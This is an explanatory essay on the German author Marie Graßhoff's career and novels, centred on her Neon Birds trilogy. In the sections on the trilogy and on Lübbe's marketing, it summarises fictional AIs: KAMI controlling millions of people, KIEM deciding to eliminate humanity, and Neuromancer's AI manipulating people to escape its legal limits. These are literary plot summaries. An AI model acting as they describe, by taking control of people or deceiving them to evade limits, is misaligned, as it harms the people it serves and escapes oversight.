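# Marie Graßhoff: Career, Novels and Fiction about Artificial Intelligence

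## How did Marie Graßhoff become a professional novelist?

Marie Graßhoff, born in Halberstadt in 1990, is a German author of fantasy and science fiction. Her best-known work is the Neon Birds trilogy, set in 2101, in which an artificial intelligence called KAMI takes control of people through a technological virus. The Cologne publisher Bastei Lübbe released the trilogy under its Lübbe imprint in 2019 and 2020, and the first volume has reached at least a fifth edition.

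The trilogy is probably prominent partly because it had little competition in Germany. Lübbe sells it as cyberpunk, meaning science fiction about advanced computing and altered bodies in a troubled society. In a 2020 issue of PHANTAST, a German magazine for fantastic literature, Madera, Bergschneider and colleagues noted that the genre never really caught on in Germany. They recommended *Neon Birds* to readers curious about a modern, less gloomy variant.

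By the time that book came out, Graßhoff had been writing for about two decades.

### School, university and the agency years

This section relies mostly on two short biographies from different stages of Graßhoff's career. The older one accompanies the novel listed as her *Weltasche 1* on the reading platform READO. It reads like a fairy tale, with a birth shortly before Christmas on a snowy day in the Harz and a child who finds the worlds in her head too large to keep there. The later one, in her novel *Neon Birds* (2019), is a plain list of places and jobs. Both are in the third person, so neither can safely be treated as Graßhoff's own words. They agree on the outline, and each includes details the other lacks.

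According to the older biography, Graßhoff began writing stories in primary school. At 14 she started *Seraphine*, which the biography calls her first series of novels. Because her birthday is in late December, she would have started it in 2005 or, at the earliest, in the last days of 2004. This is when she began writing at novel length, not when the work was published.

After the Abitur, the German school-leaving examination, Graßhoff moved to Mainz and took a bachelor's degree in linguistics and Buchwissenschaft, the study of how people make, sell and read books. She then worked for some years as a social media manager at a large agency before going freelance as an author and graphic designer. According to the *Neon Birds* profile, she lives in Leipzig.

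Neither biography dates these steps. Graßhoff was born at the end of 1990, so assuming no long interruptions, she probably started university around 2010 and the agency job a few years later, and most likely went freelance in the mid-2010s. These estimates could be off by a couple of years.

The older biography already describes Graßhoff as a freelancer. It names the Kernstaub trilogy as the project then taking up her energy and mentions no book from Lübbe. So she seems to have given up regular employment before *Neon Birds*, and that novel's success can't have financed the decision.

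Going freelance did not make her a full-time novelist either. According to the same text, she enjoyed a variety of creative jobs by day and still used "every free hour of the day and night" for writing. She wrote her novels in the hours left over from other work, as she presumably had at the agency, and graphic design was her second trade. The German Literature Archive in Marbach lists both occupations in its catalogue entry, DLA Marbach's *Graßhoff, Marie (1990-)*, along with a third, poet, which the two biographies omit.

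Graßhoff's biographies describe her as writing throughout her studies and her agency job. They don't present either as training for a career as a novelist, although her knowledge of the book trade, professional social media experience and page design skills gave her an obvious advantage in getting her novels noticed.

### Kernstaub and Weltasche

The Kernstaub series is Graßhoff's main work from the years before she published with Lübbe. It mixes fantasy with science fiction. The universe is in danger, but it is also the enemy of the heroine, Mara, and has only ever wanted her dead. The title of the first book, *Kernstaub*, translates roughly as "core dust". The core appears to be a power in the story that an English-language review of the second book calls the nucleus. Mara loses nearly all her abilities when she encounters it.

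*Weltasche* ("world ash"), subtitled *Über das Gift an Quallenmembranen* ("On the poison on jellyfish membranes"), picks up immediately afterwards. Mara is looking for A'en's soul, which is in one of countless jellyfish. She does not know how to find the right one or how to return a soul to a body. She has almost succeeded when she ends up in the hands of a cult whose members believe they can speak to an old god through her. The god is real, and as he wakes, an unknown force rises with him and threatens the whole universe. Although the world would rather be rid of her, Mara begins to repair it piece by piece.

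Graßhoff tells this story from the points of view of four characters. The first is Mara, and the second is Theia, a minor character in *Kernstaub* who now gets chapters about her past and why she hates the inhabitants of Earth. The third is Theia's stepdaughter Leo, who can talk in her thoughts with the world's trees and learn almost the entire history of the universe from them, as far as they are willing to share it. The fourth is a second Mara, who lives in a nearly perfect world where her brother Lewin and another character, Juan, are still alive. The book eventually explains why two Maras exist at once.

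This plot summary comes from a review on the blog Blattzirkus, which gives one enthusiastic reader's opinion and can't represent the book's reception as a whole. It is more useful than most five-star reviews because the reviewer had reservations about the first volume, *Kernstaub*. They had found Mara so weepy and naive that the book took them a long time to finish. In *Weltasche*, they found her changed by her experiences and much easier to read about, though Theia stood out most to them. They describe the prose as ornate and say it took some getting back into, but they thought a simpler style would not have suited the series. They recommend it to people who like thick books.

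The reviewer also describes a carefully made book, with a cover almost filled by a blue spot colour (a separately mixed ink) and a detailed drawing of a jellyfish at the head of every chapter. Given her other profession, Graßhoff may well have designed it herself, but the reviewer does not name a designer.

Near the end of the undated review, the reviewer asks, "Book 3, where are you?" The older biography refers to a Kernstaub trilogy, so a third volume was planned, and the reviewer was still waiting for it.

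### Die Schöpfer der Wolken

Graßhoff set another novel, *Die Schöpfer der Wolken*, in present-day cities rather than outer space. According to the synopsis on BookBeat, an audiobook and e-book service, a young woman named Ciara can read other people's dreams like books, and only her eldest brother Koba, a writer, knows about it. When Koba dies in unexplained circumstances, Ciara follows his last wish and takes his newest manuscript to a shady publisher in Shanghai, where she meets other people with unusual abilities. Then earthquakes shake the entire planet, clocks run erratically and other dimensions push in through mirrors. The group tries to find out where its abilities come from and what is causing these events.

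The title means "the creators of the clouds". Judging by its premise, the novel is fantasy like the Kernstaub books, wherever it falls in the sequence. All three are about worlds in danger of ending, so none is a dystopia in the ordinary sense. A dystopia requires a society that has gone wrong but keeps running, with institutions for the characters to live under. Graßhoff built such a society in *Neon Birds*, with its walled exclusion zones and celebrity soldiers.

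Some elements of her earlier novels still carried over into *Neon Birds*. A cult in *Weltasche* tries to reach an old god, and the sects in *Neon Birds* worship KAMI as a machine god. *Die Schöpfer der Wolken* and *Neon Birds* are also both broadly about a handful of young adults trying to stop a collapse.

### The move to Lübbe

Lübbe published *Neon Birds* as a 464-page paperback on 27 November 2019. Neither biography explains how Graßhoff came to Lübbe, whether through an agent, a submission or an editor who had read her earlier novels.

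The year 2019 was bad for small presses. In the foreword to the PHANTAST issue, Madera and colleagues recall that the book wholesaler KNV became insolvent, its competitor Libri dropped titles from its range, and Feder & Schwert, a long-established publisher of fantastic literature, also became insolvent. Small presses depend on wholesalers to get their books into shops. Much German-language science fiction reaches readers through self-publishing instead, which the magazine describes as important and often innovative. The fantasy author Farina de Waard founded a publishing house for her own series and won the Leipzig Book Fair's prize for independent authors in 2015.

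A big publisher could distribute a book widely but did not necessarily get it noticed. Midlist authors were complaining that large publishers cut costs wherever they could and spent their advertising money on a few famous names. Some could not find their own new books on their publisher's stand at a fair. *Neon Birds* was not overlooked in this way, though the change of publisher alone would not have ensured that.

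Bastei Lübbe was an unsurprising publisher for the book, since it had been among the houses that followed Heyne, the leading West German publisher of translated science fiction, into the genre decades earlier. West German writers gradually got into print as a result. Andreas Brandhorst, who made his name with the seven-volume space opera *Kantaki*, had by then also turned to near-future thrillers, one of them about artificial intelligence. Graßhoff made a roughly similar move, from a universe of gods and jellyfish to the Earth of 2101, although she started from something much closer to fantasy.

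Graßhoff was still publishing with Lübbe five years after *Neon Birds*. A new novel of hers was the only title under "Fantasy" in the autumn and winter edition of Bastei Lübbe's *Foreign Rights Guide* (2024), the catalogue from which the company offers its books to publishers abroad.

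## How did Graßhoff come to write about artificial intelligence?

Neither Graßhoff's author biographies nor Lübbe's descriptions of the Neon Birds trilogy explain why she chose artificial intelligence as a subject. She is more likely to have explained it in an interview with the German website Literatopia dated 13 January 2020, about seven weeks after *Neon Birds* came out. Madera and colleagues link to the interview at the end of their review in PHANTAST.

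Neither Covid-19 nor the chatbot boom can have prompted the story. The first volume, which features a virus and sealed-off zones, came out in November 2019, before the public had heard of Covid-19. The last volume followed in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Lübbe published all three books, about 1,400 pages in total, within eleven months, so Graßhoff had probably worked out much of the story before the first reviews appeared.

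Other writers in Germany were also writing about artificial intelligence at the time. Examples include Andreas Brandhorst's thriller and *Message*, a 2019 comic by Cristin Wendt and Ronja Büscher about a computer program that turns on humanity. In the same issue of PHANTAST, Madera and colleagues suggest that future technology fascinates people less now that they live with virtual reality, AI and smart homes. They think science fiction now focuses more on people, including their hopes, fears and sense of who they are. The trilogy fits that description fairly well, since its plot comes to depend on whether a machine has a personality.

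### From super soldiers to KAMI

According to Bastei Lübbe's rights guide for autumn and winter 2020, the catastrophe in the trilogy began as a military project to create super soldiers using nanocomputers, which are microscopic computers. The experiment got out of control and left behind a technological virus that turns the people it infects into "hyper-functional cyborgs", part human and part machine, who obey KAMI.

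Lübbe's summary does not explain whether the developers built the artificial intelligence KAMI to run the nanocomputers or whether it emerged from them by accident. Graßhoff gives more of the background in the first novel, through short information pages between the chapters. These cover the history of the virus, the military and the Moja, the book's name for the cyborgs.

By 2101 the authorities treat the infected as a threat and hunt them down, lock them up in restricted zones or kill them, but KAMI still grows stronger. The soldiers who fight the cyborgs are also super soldiers, so humanity is defending itself with what the failed experiment was meant to produce. In Graßhoff's first volume these soldiers are stars all over the world. The walls around the zones have begun to crumble, and some people no longer see KAMI as an enemy. They have formed sects and worship it as a machine god.

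The society behind the walls is surprisingly pleasant. According to Madera and colleagues, a cold war in the 21st century ended with the fall of every government, and a world council took over. A common enemy, KAMI, and a form of near-teleportation called the Cyber Trip, also the title of the second book, made this possible. The state owns all the corporations and pays everyone a basic income. Most people avoid animal products, though there is a thriving black market in them. Climate change and pollution have badly damaged the planet, but people seem to have learned from it. Ulan Bator, the capital of Mongolia, is a green city with planted balconies and façades that glow in neon colours at night.

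This is why the magazine places the book partly in solarpunk, a relative of cyberpunk that imagines greener and more hopeful futures. The setting also matters for the AI plot. In a lot of cyberpunk, powerful companies run a corrupt society, and dangerous technology is one more symptom of the corruption. Graßhoff's world has nationalised the companies and feeds everyone, yet it still has KAMI, so greed is not an obvious cause, at least not in 2101. The reviewer does find weak points and inhumane sides to the system on closer inspection, presumably including the treatment of the infected.

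The story follows four young adults. Lübbe tells foreign publishers that they come from various social classes, but the PHANTAST reviewer found them less varied than the blurb suggested. They are all about the same age, and three of them are in the military. One soldier is worn down by his work and increasingly doubts both its purpose and the sanity of his superiors. Another, Okijen, is funny and compassionate, but also a brutal fighter. The fourth character, Andra, drifts into the group from outside.

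### Andra and the personality of KAMI

In *Cyber Trips* (2020), Graßhoff complicates what at first looks like a simple war between humanity and a machine. Humanity has suffered a severe setback, and the virus has infected millions more people, who have lost their will. Researchers worldwide are looking for a cure, but Andra, now a fighter herself, tries to contact KAMI instead because she is convinced that the program has developed a personality.

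The efforts to find a cure and to make contact with KAMI rest on different ideas of what has gone wrong. People seeking a cure treat KAMI as a disease. If doctors can remove the virus from people's bodies, it doesn't matter whether anything behind it thinks or feels. Contact only makes sense if there is someone to talk to. KAMI might then have reasons for what it does, and might change its mind or accept a bargain. Destroying it would also be a moral problem, which it isn't for people who think of KAMI as a malfunctioning weapon.

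Andra could be right about the personality and still be wrong to trust it. A being with its own character can be cruel, and this one has taken away the will of millions. The book's description also presents the personality only as Andra's conviction. A reader starting the second volume can't know whether she has understood something everyone else has missed or is making a milder version of the sects' mistake.

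In Graßhoff's *Beta Hearts* (2020), civilisation is close to collapse when a new weapon brings hope. The weapon is a person who seems able to stand up to KAMI. Andra now has the mission of destroying KAMI but doubts whether she should. Lübbe's description of the novel also raises the question of whether humanity can still be saved, and whether it deserves to be.

Lübbe's public description ends there, and the text with the audiobook on LoveReading, a British book site, is the same. Neither reveals whether KAMI survives or whether Andra was right about it, so it would be a mistake to describe the trilogy as a story about making peace with a machine or about the folly of trying.

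### An accident or an enemy?

The danger in these books begins by accident. In Lübbe's summary, the developers want better soldiers and have no plan to enslave humanity, but they lose control of the technology they are using. Once KAMI exists, the infected obey it, which means that KAMI wants something from them.

KAMI's motive is much less clear than that of KIEM, the program in *Message*. People created KIEM to solve the problems caused by climate change. It helped for a while, then concluded that the only way left to protect nature was to rid the Earth of humans. KIEM is dangerous because it takes its task too far. KAMI, as Lübbe describes it, has no such task. Making super soldiers does not lead in any obvious way to taking over the population, unless KAMI is still turning people into soldiers and has stopped taking orders. That reading fits the premise, but Lübbe's descriptions do not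 confirm it.

KAMI's behaviour in the first volume doesn't clarify much. The PHANTAST reviewer was puzzled that the Moja, supposedly of superior intelligence, at first seem to know no tactic except brutal frontal assault. This may be a flaw in the book, but it would also be consistent with an intelligence that has not yet needed subtler tactics, or one whose real plans are different. A first volume can reasonably leave that unexplained.

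The accident also doesn't explain everything that people do afterwards. The government chose to create the restricted zones and kill the infected, and it could have chosen otherwise. The people in the zones did nothing except catch a virus, and if a cure is possible, as the researchers in *Cyber Trips* hope, then soldiers have been killing patients and becoming famous for it. After reading *Neon Birds*, the PHANTAST reviewer was no longer sure who the real enemy was. In its text for *Beta Hearts*, Lübbe asks whether humanity is worth saving, a doubt already present in the first book.

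### Machine gods and older gods

KAMI's worshippers resemble the cult in *Weltasche*, which tries to reach its old god through the heroine. In both stories, people turn to a real power that could destroy them. The cult's god wakes up, and KAMI controls millions of bodies.

The god in *Weltasche* is ancient, while people made KAMI, or at least the technology behind it, within the characters' history. The sects in *Neon Birds* therefore worship the product of a failed military experiment, and they don't need a medium to prove that it exists because the evidence is walled off nearby.

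The name KAMI is apt because *kami* is the Japanese word for the gods and spirits of Shinto. Madera and colleagues write that the novel reminds them of Japanese animated films, partly because of its Japanese terms and KAMI's mystical side. The publisher, Lübbe, also moved towards religious language. In its text for the first volume, only the sects call KAMI a god. Lübbe itself later calls KAMI a "program" and then, by the third volume, a "godlike being".

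Graßhoff also writes about sects in fiction without artificial intelligence. In *Hard Liquor*, another of her novels listed by LoveReading, a sect abducts a descendant of old gods because it wants her powers. This plot is closer to that of *Weltasche* than anything in the descriptions of *Neon Birds* is. Cults may just be a device she likes. The resemblance does not prove that she developed KAMI from the god in *Weltasche*, but it makes the trilogy look less like a break with her fantasy novels than the change of genre suggests.

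### How Lübbe sells the trilogy

Bastei Lübbe presents the trilogy to foreign publishers as clever fiction about "the dangers of technological progress" and the next stage in the age of machines. It recommends the books to anyone who liked William Gibson's *Neuromancer* or Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the basis for the film *Blade Runner*.

This is sales copy, and the catalogue uses the same formula for many of its books. On the page before Graßhoff's, Lübbe offers a fantasy novel to readers of Jasper Fforde, and near the front it offers an adventure about lost Carthaginian gold to readers of Clive Cussler. The comparisons help a foreign editor see where a book might be shelved, but they are not evidence that Graßhoff had read Gibson or Dick, let alone that either gave her the idea.

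They are partly right as descriptions of the books. Dick's novel, published in 1968, follows a bounty hunter who kills escaped androids that are very hard to tell from humans. He keeps an electric sheep because he can't afford a living animal. *Neon Birds* has mechanical cats, which the PHANTAST reviewer took as an allusion to those sheep. The moral problem is also similar, since professionals in both stories kill beings with human bodies, and both stories raise the question of whether they should. Graßhoff's version is harsher in one respect, because the Moja used to be ordinary people.

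The case for Gibson is more mixed. *Neuromancer* (1984) made cyberspace famous as a place that hackers enter with their minds. The reviewer rather missed cyberspace in *Neon Birds*, along with the speed and hardness of cyberpunk prose. But the plot of *Neuromancer* is also about an artificial intelligence that manipulates people to escape its legal limits and merge with another. The humans working for it learn its purpose only gradually. Readers interested mainly in KAMI may find the comparison more helpful than the reviewer did.

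The phrase "the dangers of technological progress" is the weaker part of the pitch. It fits the failed experiment but leaves out the clean cities and the basic income, and it has little to do with Andra. She asks whether people are about to destroy someone, which concerns danger to the technology as much as danger from it.

### Graßhoff and real artificial intelligence

The line about technological progress is Lübbe's, and the catalogue does not attribute it to Graßhoff. The catalogue directly quotes Bruce Baxter, who wrote the Carthaginian adventure, on how much he loves old cliffhangers, but Graßhoff's entry contains only a short biography, with nothing from her about AI.

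Her characters' views cannot be taken as Graßhoff's own either, because she wrote characters who disagree. Andra believes that KAMI has a personality, the sects believe that it is a god, and the authorities want it destroyed. Treating Andra as Graßhoff's spokesperson because she is the most sympathetic would be guesswork, and even if the ending proved Andra right, she would be right only about an invented machine in 2101.

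Generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, raises questions that the trilogy doesn't address. It could affect both trades named in Graßhoff's biographies, since a publisher can use it to draft prose or make a cover. An author can write warmly about an imaginary AI but refuse to use a real one for her manuscripts, or the reverse, so only a statement from Graßhoff herself could establish her position on either use.

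## How were the books received, and what did Graßhoff write next?

### Reviews of *Neon Birds*

Anne Gugler reviewed *Neon Birds* in *Freiburger Nachrichten*, a Swiss regional newspaper, on 15 March 2021. By then the novel had been out for more than fifteen months, and Lübbe had finished publishing the trilogy. Gugler recommended the book to people who like dystopias and science fiction, and wrote that it leaves hardly any time to breathe and often causes goosebumps. An online bookseller quotes these lines in its listing for the novel, with a cut in the middle. Because shops quote reviews to sell books, the listing would leave out any objections Gugler had.

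Judith Madera's review is a better guide because it is complete and mixed. The four-page review starts on page 127 of PHANTAST 23, the 2020 issue in which Madera and colleagues surveyed German-language fantastic literature. She enjoyed the worldbuilding and the allusions to science-fiction classics, and the dramatic finale led her to expect an exciting second volume.

Madera liked all four protagonists, but not equally. Okijen is a colonel at 21 and has had so much of his body rebuilt that he is now a cyborg himself. She found him a perfect mixture of humour, charm and melancholy. Flover would rather be drawing comics, but he belongs to a special unit that finds and kills infected people outside the restricted zones, including some who are still human. Madera considered these two the stronger half of the cast. Luke, a cadet who faked his CV to get into the military and dotes on a hen called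 Gerta, seemed a little colourless to her at first. Andra, who moves in with Okijen after losing everything, sometimes seemed to her just an appendage to him.

The complaint about Andra looks more serious in hindsight. Lübbe's descriptions of the second and third volumes name no other human character, and the question of KAMI's personality comes to depend on her judgement. Yet she is missing even from the main character profiles in the first book's extras. Madera wondered whether this was a mistake, but expected that Andra and Luke might gain depth in *Cyber Trips*.

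Gugler and Madera disagree about the pace. The book starts fast, with an attack on Luke's station in northern China that opens the gates of the restricted zone and lets out the Moja, who kill everyone in their way. But Madera, who was comparing the novel with other cyberpunk, thought that despite all the action it read like a long opening sequence, carried mostly by how its protagonists get on with each other. Readers who pick it up as an adventure about four young people may well side with Gugler.

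Madera also had smaller objections. She found some clichés among the minor characters, along with two "very cool" women, and not all the technology made sense to her. She also gives KAMI's motive, which Lübbe's descriptions leave out. KAMI wants to optimise humanity and would take away everything that makes people human in the process. This makes it more like KIEM in the comic *Message* than Lübbe's summaries suggest, because both programs pursue an improvement that their victims would not recognise as one.

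Markus Drevermann reviewed the first volume of *Message* in the same issue and made similar complaints. He found most of its characters pale and thought the book served mainly to make readers curious. Madera and Gugler reviewed only *Neon Birds*, so neither review is a verdict on the whole trilogy, particularly not on how Graßhoff resolves the conflict with KAMI.

Coverage in just a specialist magazine and a regional newspaper was fairly normal for the genre, even for a book that went through several printings. In the lead article of PHANTAST 23, Eva Bergschneider complains that the arts pages of German newspapers still ignore fantastic literature. She quotes the critic Elke Heidenreich, who said in 2004 that she hated it when people with furry ears performed wonders. Bergschneider thinks the genre can manage without such critics because other media are now closer to its readers.

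### Prizes

Graßhoff's publisher, Lübbe, calls her a two-time winner of the LovelyBooks Reader Prize on its English-language page for *Arc & Ruin* (2025). Users of LovelyBooks, a German online community for readers, choose the winners by vote. Winning twice suggests that Graßhoff has a large or unusually committed readership, but the prize is not a critical judgement, as a jury's decision would be.

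Lübbe gives no years, titles or categories, so the claim does not connect either prize to the Neon Birds trilogy. The publisher's page for Graßhoff's *Heart & Shadow* (2024), published seven months before *Arc & Ruin*, does not mention the prizes. She could have won one of them in between, or, just as possibly, somebody at Lübbe rewrote the sales points.

German-language science fiction and fantasy has several other awards. A jury chooses the winners of the Seraph, people who work in science fiction vote on the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, and a committee decides the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis. Another public vote decides the Deutscher Phantastik Preis. Lübbe credits Graßhoff with none of these. It was trying to interest foreign editors, so it would probably have mentioned a win, but it could easily have left out a nomination.

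### Printings, audiobooks and translations

*Neon Birds* reached a fifth printing, so Lübbe repeatedly expected to sell more copies than it had in stock. The number of printings doesn't establish how many copies were printed. Five printings of 2,000 copies each would total 10,000 books, and a single large first printing could easily exceed that. The bookseller's listing doesn't establish how quickly the book sold either, because its date for the fifth printing, 2019, is probably just the year of first publication.

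The evidence of quick demand is slightly better for a later novel, *Der dunkle Schwarm* (2021). Publishers often print a row of digits on the copyright page and remove the lowest one each time they reprint. The bibliographic website Author Wars records some copies with the row "2 4 5 3 1" and others with "2 4 5 3". In its entry for the second version, the site concludes that the reprint must have followed immediately. If so, shops had probably ordered more copies than Lübbe expected, although a cautious first printing would produce the same result.

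LoveReading also offers seven of her books as audiobooks, including the whole Neon Birds trilogy, narrated by Louis Friedemann Thiele. Recording a novel costs money, and producers sometimes abandon a series partway through, so a complete set with one narrator is a modest sign that the trilogy kept its audience.

All seven recordings are in German, even though LoveReading is a British site. *Neon Birds*, *Cyber Trips*, *Heart & Shadow* and *Arc & Ruin* are also German books, despite their English titles. Bastei Lübbe provides English summaries of them because it wants to sell translation rights, but its pages for the two most recent of these novels list no foreign publisher or translated edition.

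### Science fiction after KAMI

*Der dunkle Schwarm* ("The Dark Swarm") appeared the year after *Beta Hearts*. The paperback has about 350 pages, roughly a hundred fewer than *Neon Birds*. The title could fit another story about minds joined by technology, as the minds of the Moja are under KAMI, but it could also fit a story about insects or spaceships. Author Wars lists only the publishing details, so it doesn't show what the book is about.

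Lübbe followed it with Graßhoff's *Der stille Planet* ("The Silent Planet", 2023). Graßhoff is a graphic designer by trade, but the credits show that the agency Guter Punkt produced both covers from designs by Denis Holzmüller. Lübbe evidently wanted the two books to look related, perhaps because the second is a sequel or perhaps just to make her novels easy to recognise.

The copyright line named the publisher in the 2021 book and Graßhoff in the 2023 book. German law lets authors sell rights to use their work but not the copyright itself, so the difference probably reflects a new kind of contract. It might mean that she had gained some bargaining power, but publishers also change their standard wording for routine reasons.

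### Gods in New York

Two of the audiobooks are lighter fantasies set in present-day New York. LoveReading does not date them, so their position in the sequence is uncertain. Their subtitles, "the taste of the night" and "the taste of fire", mark them as a pair.

In *Hard Liquor*, Tycho works behind a bar and is descended from old gods. She is superhumanly strong, especially when she drinks alcohol, and keeps even her childhood friend Logan at a distance so that nobody finds out. Then a woman called Grayson claims to know her secret. When a sect kidnaps Tycho for her powers, she has to trust Grayson.

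Toma, the hero of *Spicy Noodles*, has been rejected by every university in New York and works in his grandfather Shiro's restaurant. Shiro insists that the family descends from a Shinto fire god and that some plain chopsticks they own are magical. Toma is more interested in one of the regular customers. When thieves steal the chopsticks, the chase draws Toma and the customer into a centuries-old war.

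The fire god comes from the same religious tradition as the name KAMI, but here Graßhoff treats the god as a family story that an embarrassed grandson would rather not hear. Nobody in the synopsis worships a machine, and the danger begins with a burglary.

### Spring Storm

While writing for Lübbe, Graßhoff also wrote the two-volume Spring Storm series for teenagers, which Planet! published in Stuttgart. The first book, *Blühender Verrat* (2022) ("blossoming betrayal"), has full-page illustrations by Josephine Pauluth. *Dornen der Hoffnung* (2023) ("thorns of hope") completed the series.

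A meteorite strike has given some people, called Cosmics, special abilities, and the Academy of Cosmic Powers is their boarding school. Cora's gift seems to be that she is always lucky. On her first day she meets King, a rebellious girl who can change the structure of matter and has a low opinion of her. War is approaching between the Cosmics and other humans. When someone attacks the academy, Cora and King have to work together.

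By the second book they are in love and are the most powerful students at the school. They learn that Jax, a politician who once saved Cora's life, is behind the coming war. They follow him to Berlin in search of a fragment of the source, but he already has it and is planning a coup that could end humanity.

As in *Neon Birds*, a sudden event has changed some people's bodies and the unchanged are afraid of them, but this series follows the changed people. The Moja in *Neon Birds* have lost their will and mostly appear as attackers, while Cora and King are still themselves and have a school, friends and a love story. The threat to humanity comes from an ordinary ambitious politician who wants the catastrophe, rather than from a superhuman intelligence.

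Sources place the *Spring Storm* series in different genres. Hamburg's public libraries shelve *Spring Storm 2* with science fiction for young people. The online shop Galaxus describes the book's setting as dystopian fantasy, under the slogan "Queen of Worldbuilding", and the audiobook text calls the series magical. All of these labels can be defended, because the series uses a meteorite, a science-fiction device, to explain luck.

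### The Chaos Chronicles

For the Chaos Chronicles, Lübbe settled on the label romantic fantasy, which was selling extremely well at the time. It published *Heart & Shadow* on 25 October 2024 and *Arc & Ruin* on 30 May 2025. The two books total more than 1,250 pages, and Lübbe advertises the second as having decorated inner flaps, a map and pictures of the characters. Five years earlier, the publisher had compared Graßhoff with Gibson and Dick, but it recommends these books to fans of *Fourth Wing*, Rebecca Yarros's bestseller about love and war at a school for dragon riders.

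The heroine is Rah, a 24-year-old guard from a remote village. She can free living things of a chaotic energy that makes them aggressive. The government summons her to the capital, Sartin, where creatures are attacking people, and forbids her to tell anyone why she has come. There she meets Irin, who believes the creatures are connected to the death of his friend Arlo. Rah is strongly attracted to him and also senses that something is wrong with his energy.

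In the second volume, the two separate. Rah returns to her home country to look for a way to stop the catastrophe and asks whether anyone in the temples knows where the creatures come from. Irin follows old secrets into the depths of the world and his own past. Lübbe's summary emphasizes how "devastatingly attractive" Irin is and how little Rah trusts him.

The change is partly one of emphasis, as the marketing now puts the romance firmly first. *Spring Storm* already had a couple who begin as enemies, and the books from *Kernstaub* onwards already had worlds about to end. Lübbe doesn't mention artificial intelligence in its description of either volume, and says the threat comes from an energy.

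Even so, the first volume returns to the hardest problem in *Neon Birds*, what to do with people who have become dangerous through no fault of their own. Shina, a student at the National Academy, sees her best friend Mae drinking another person's blood and concludes that Mae is full of chaotic energy. She tells her influential parents, who decide that Mae is beyond help and must die. Their decision is harder to accept because Rah, who is in the same city, can remove the energy from living things. Shina flees with Mae, whereas Flover in *Neon Birds* keeps killing the infected while his doubts grow.
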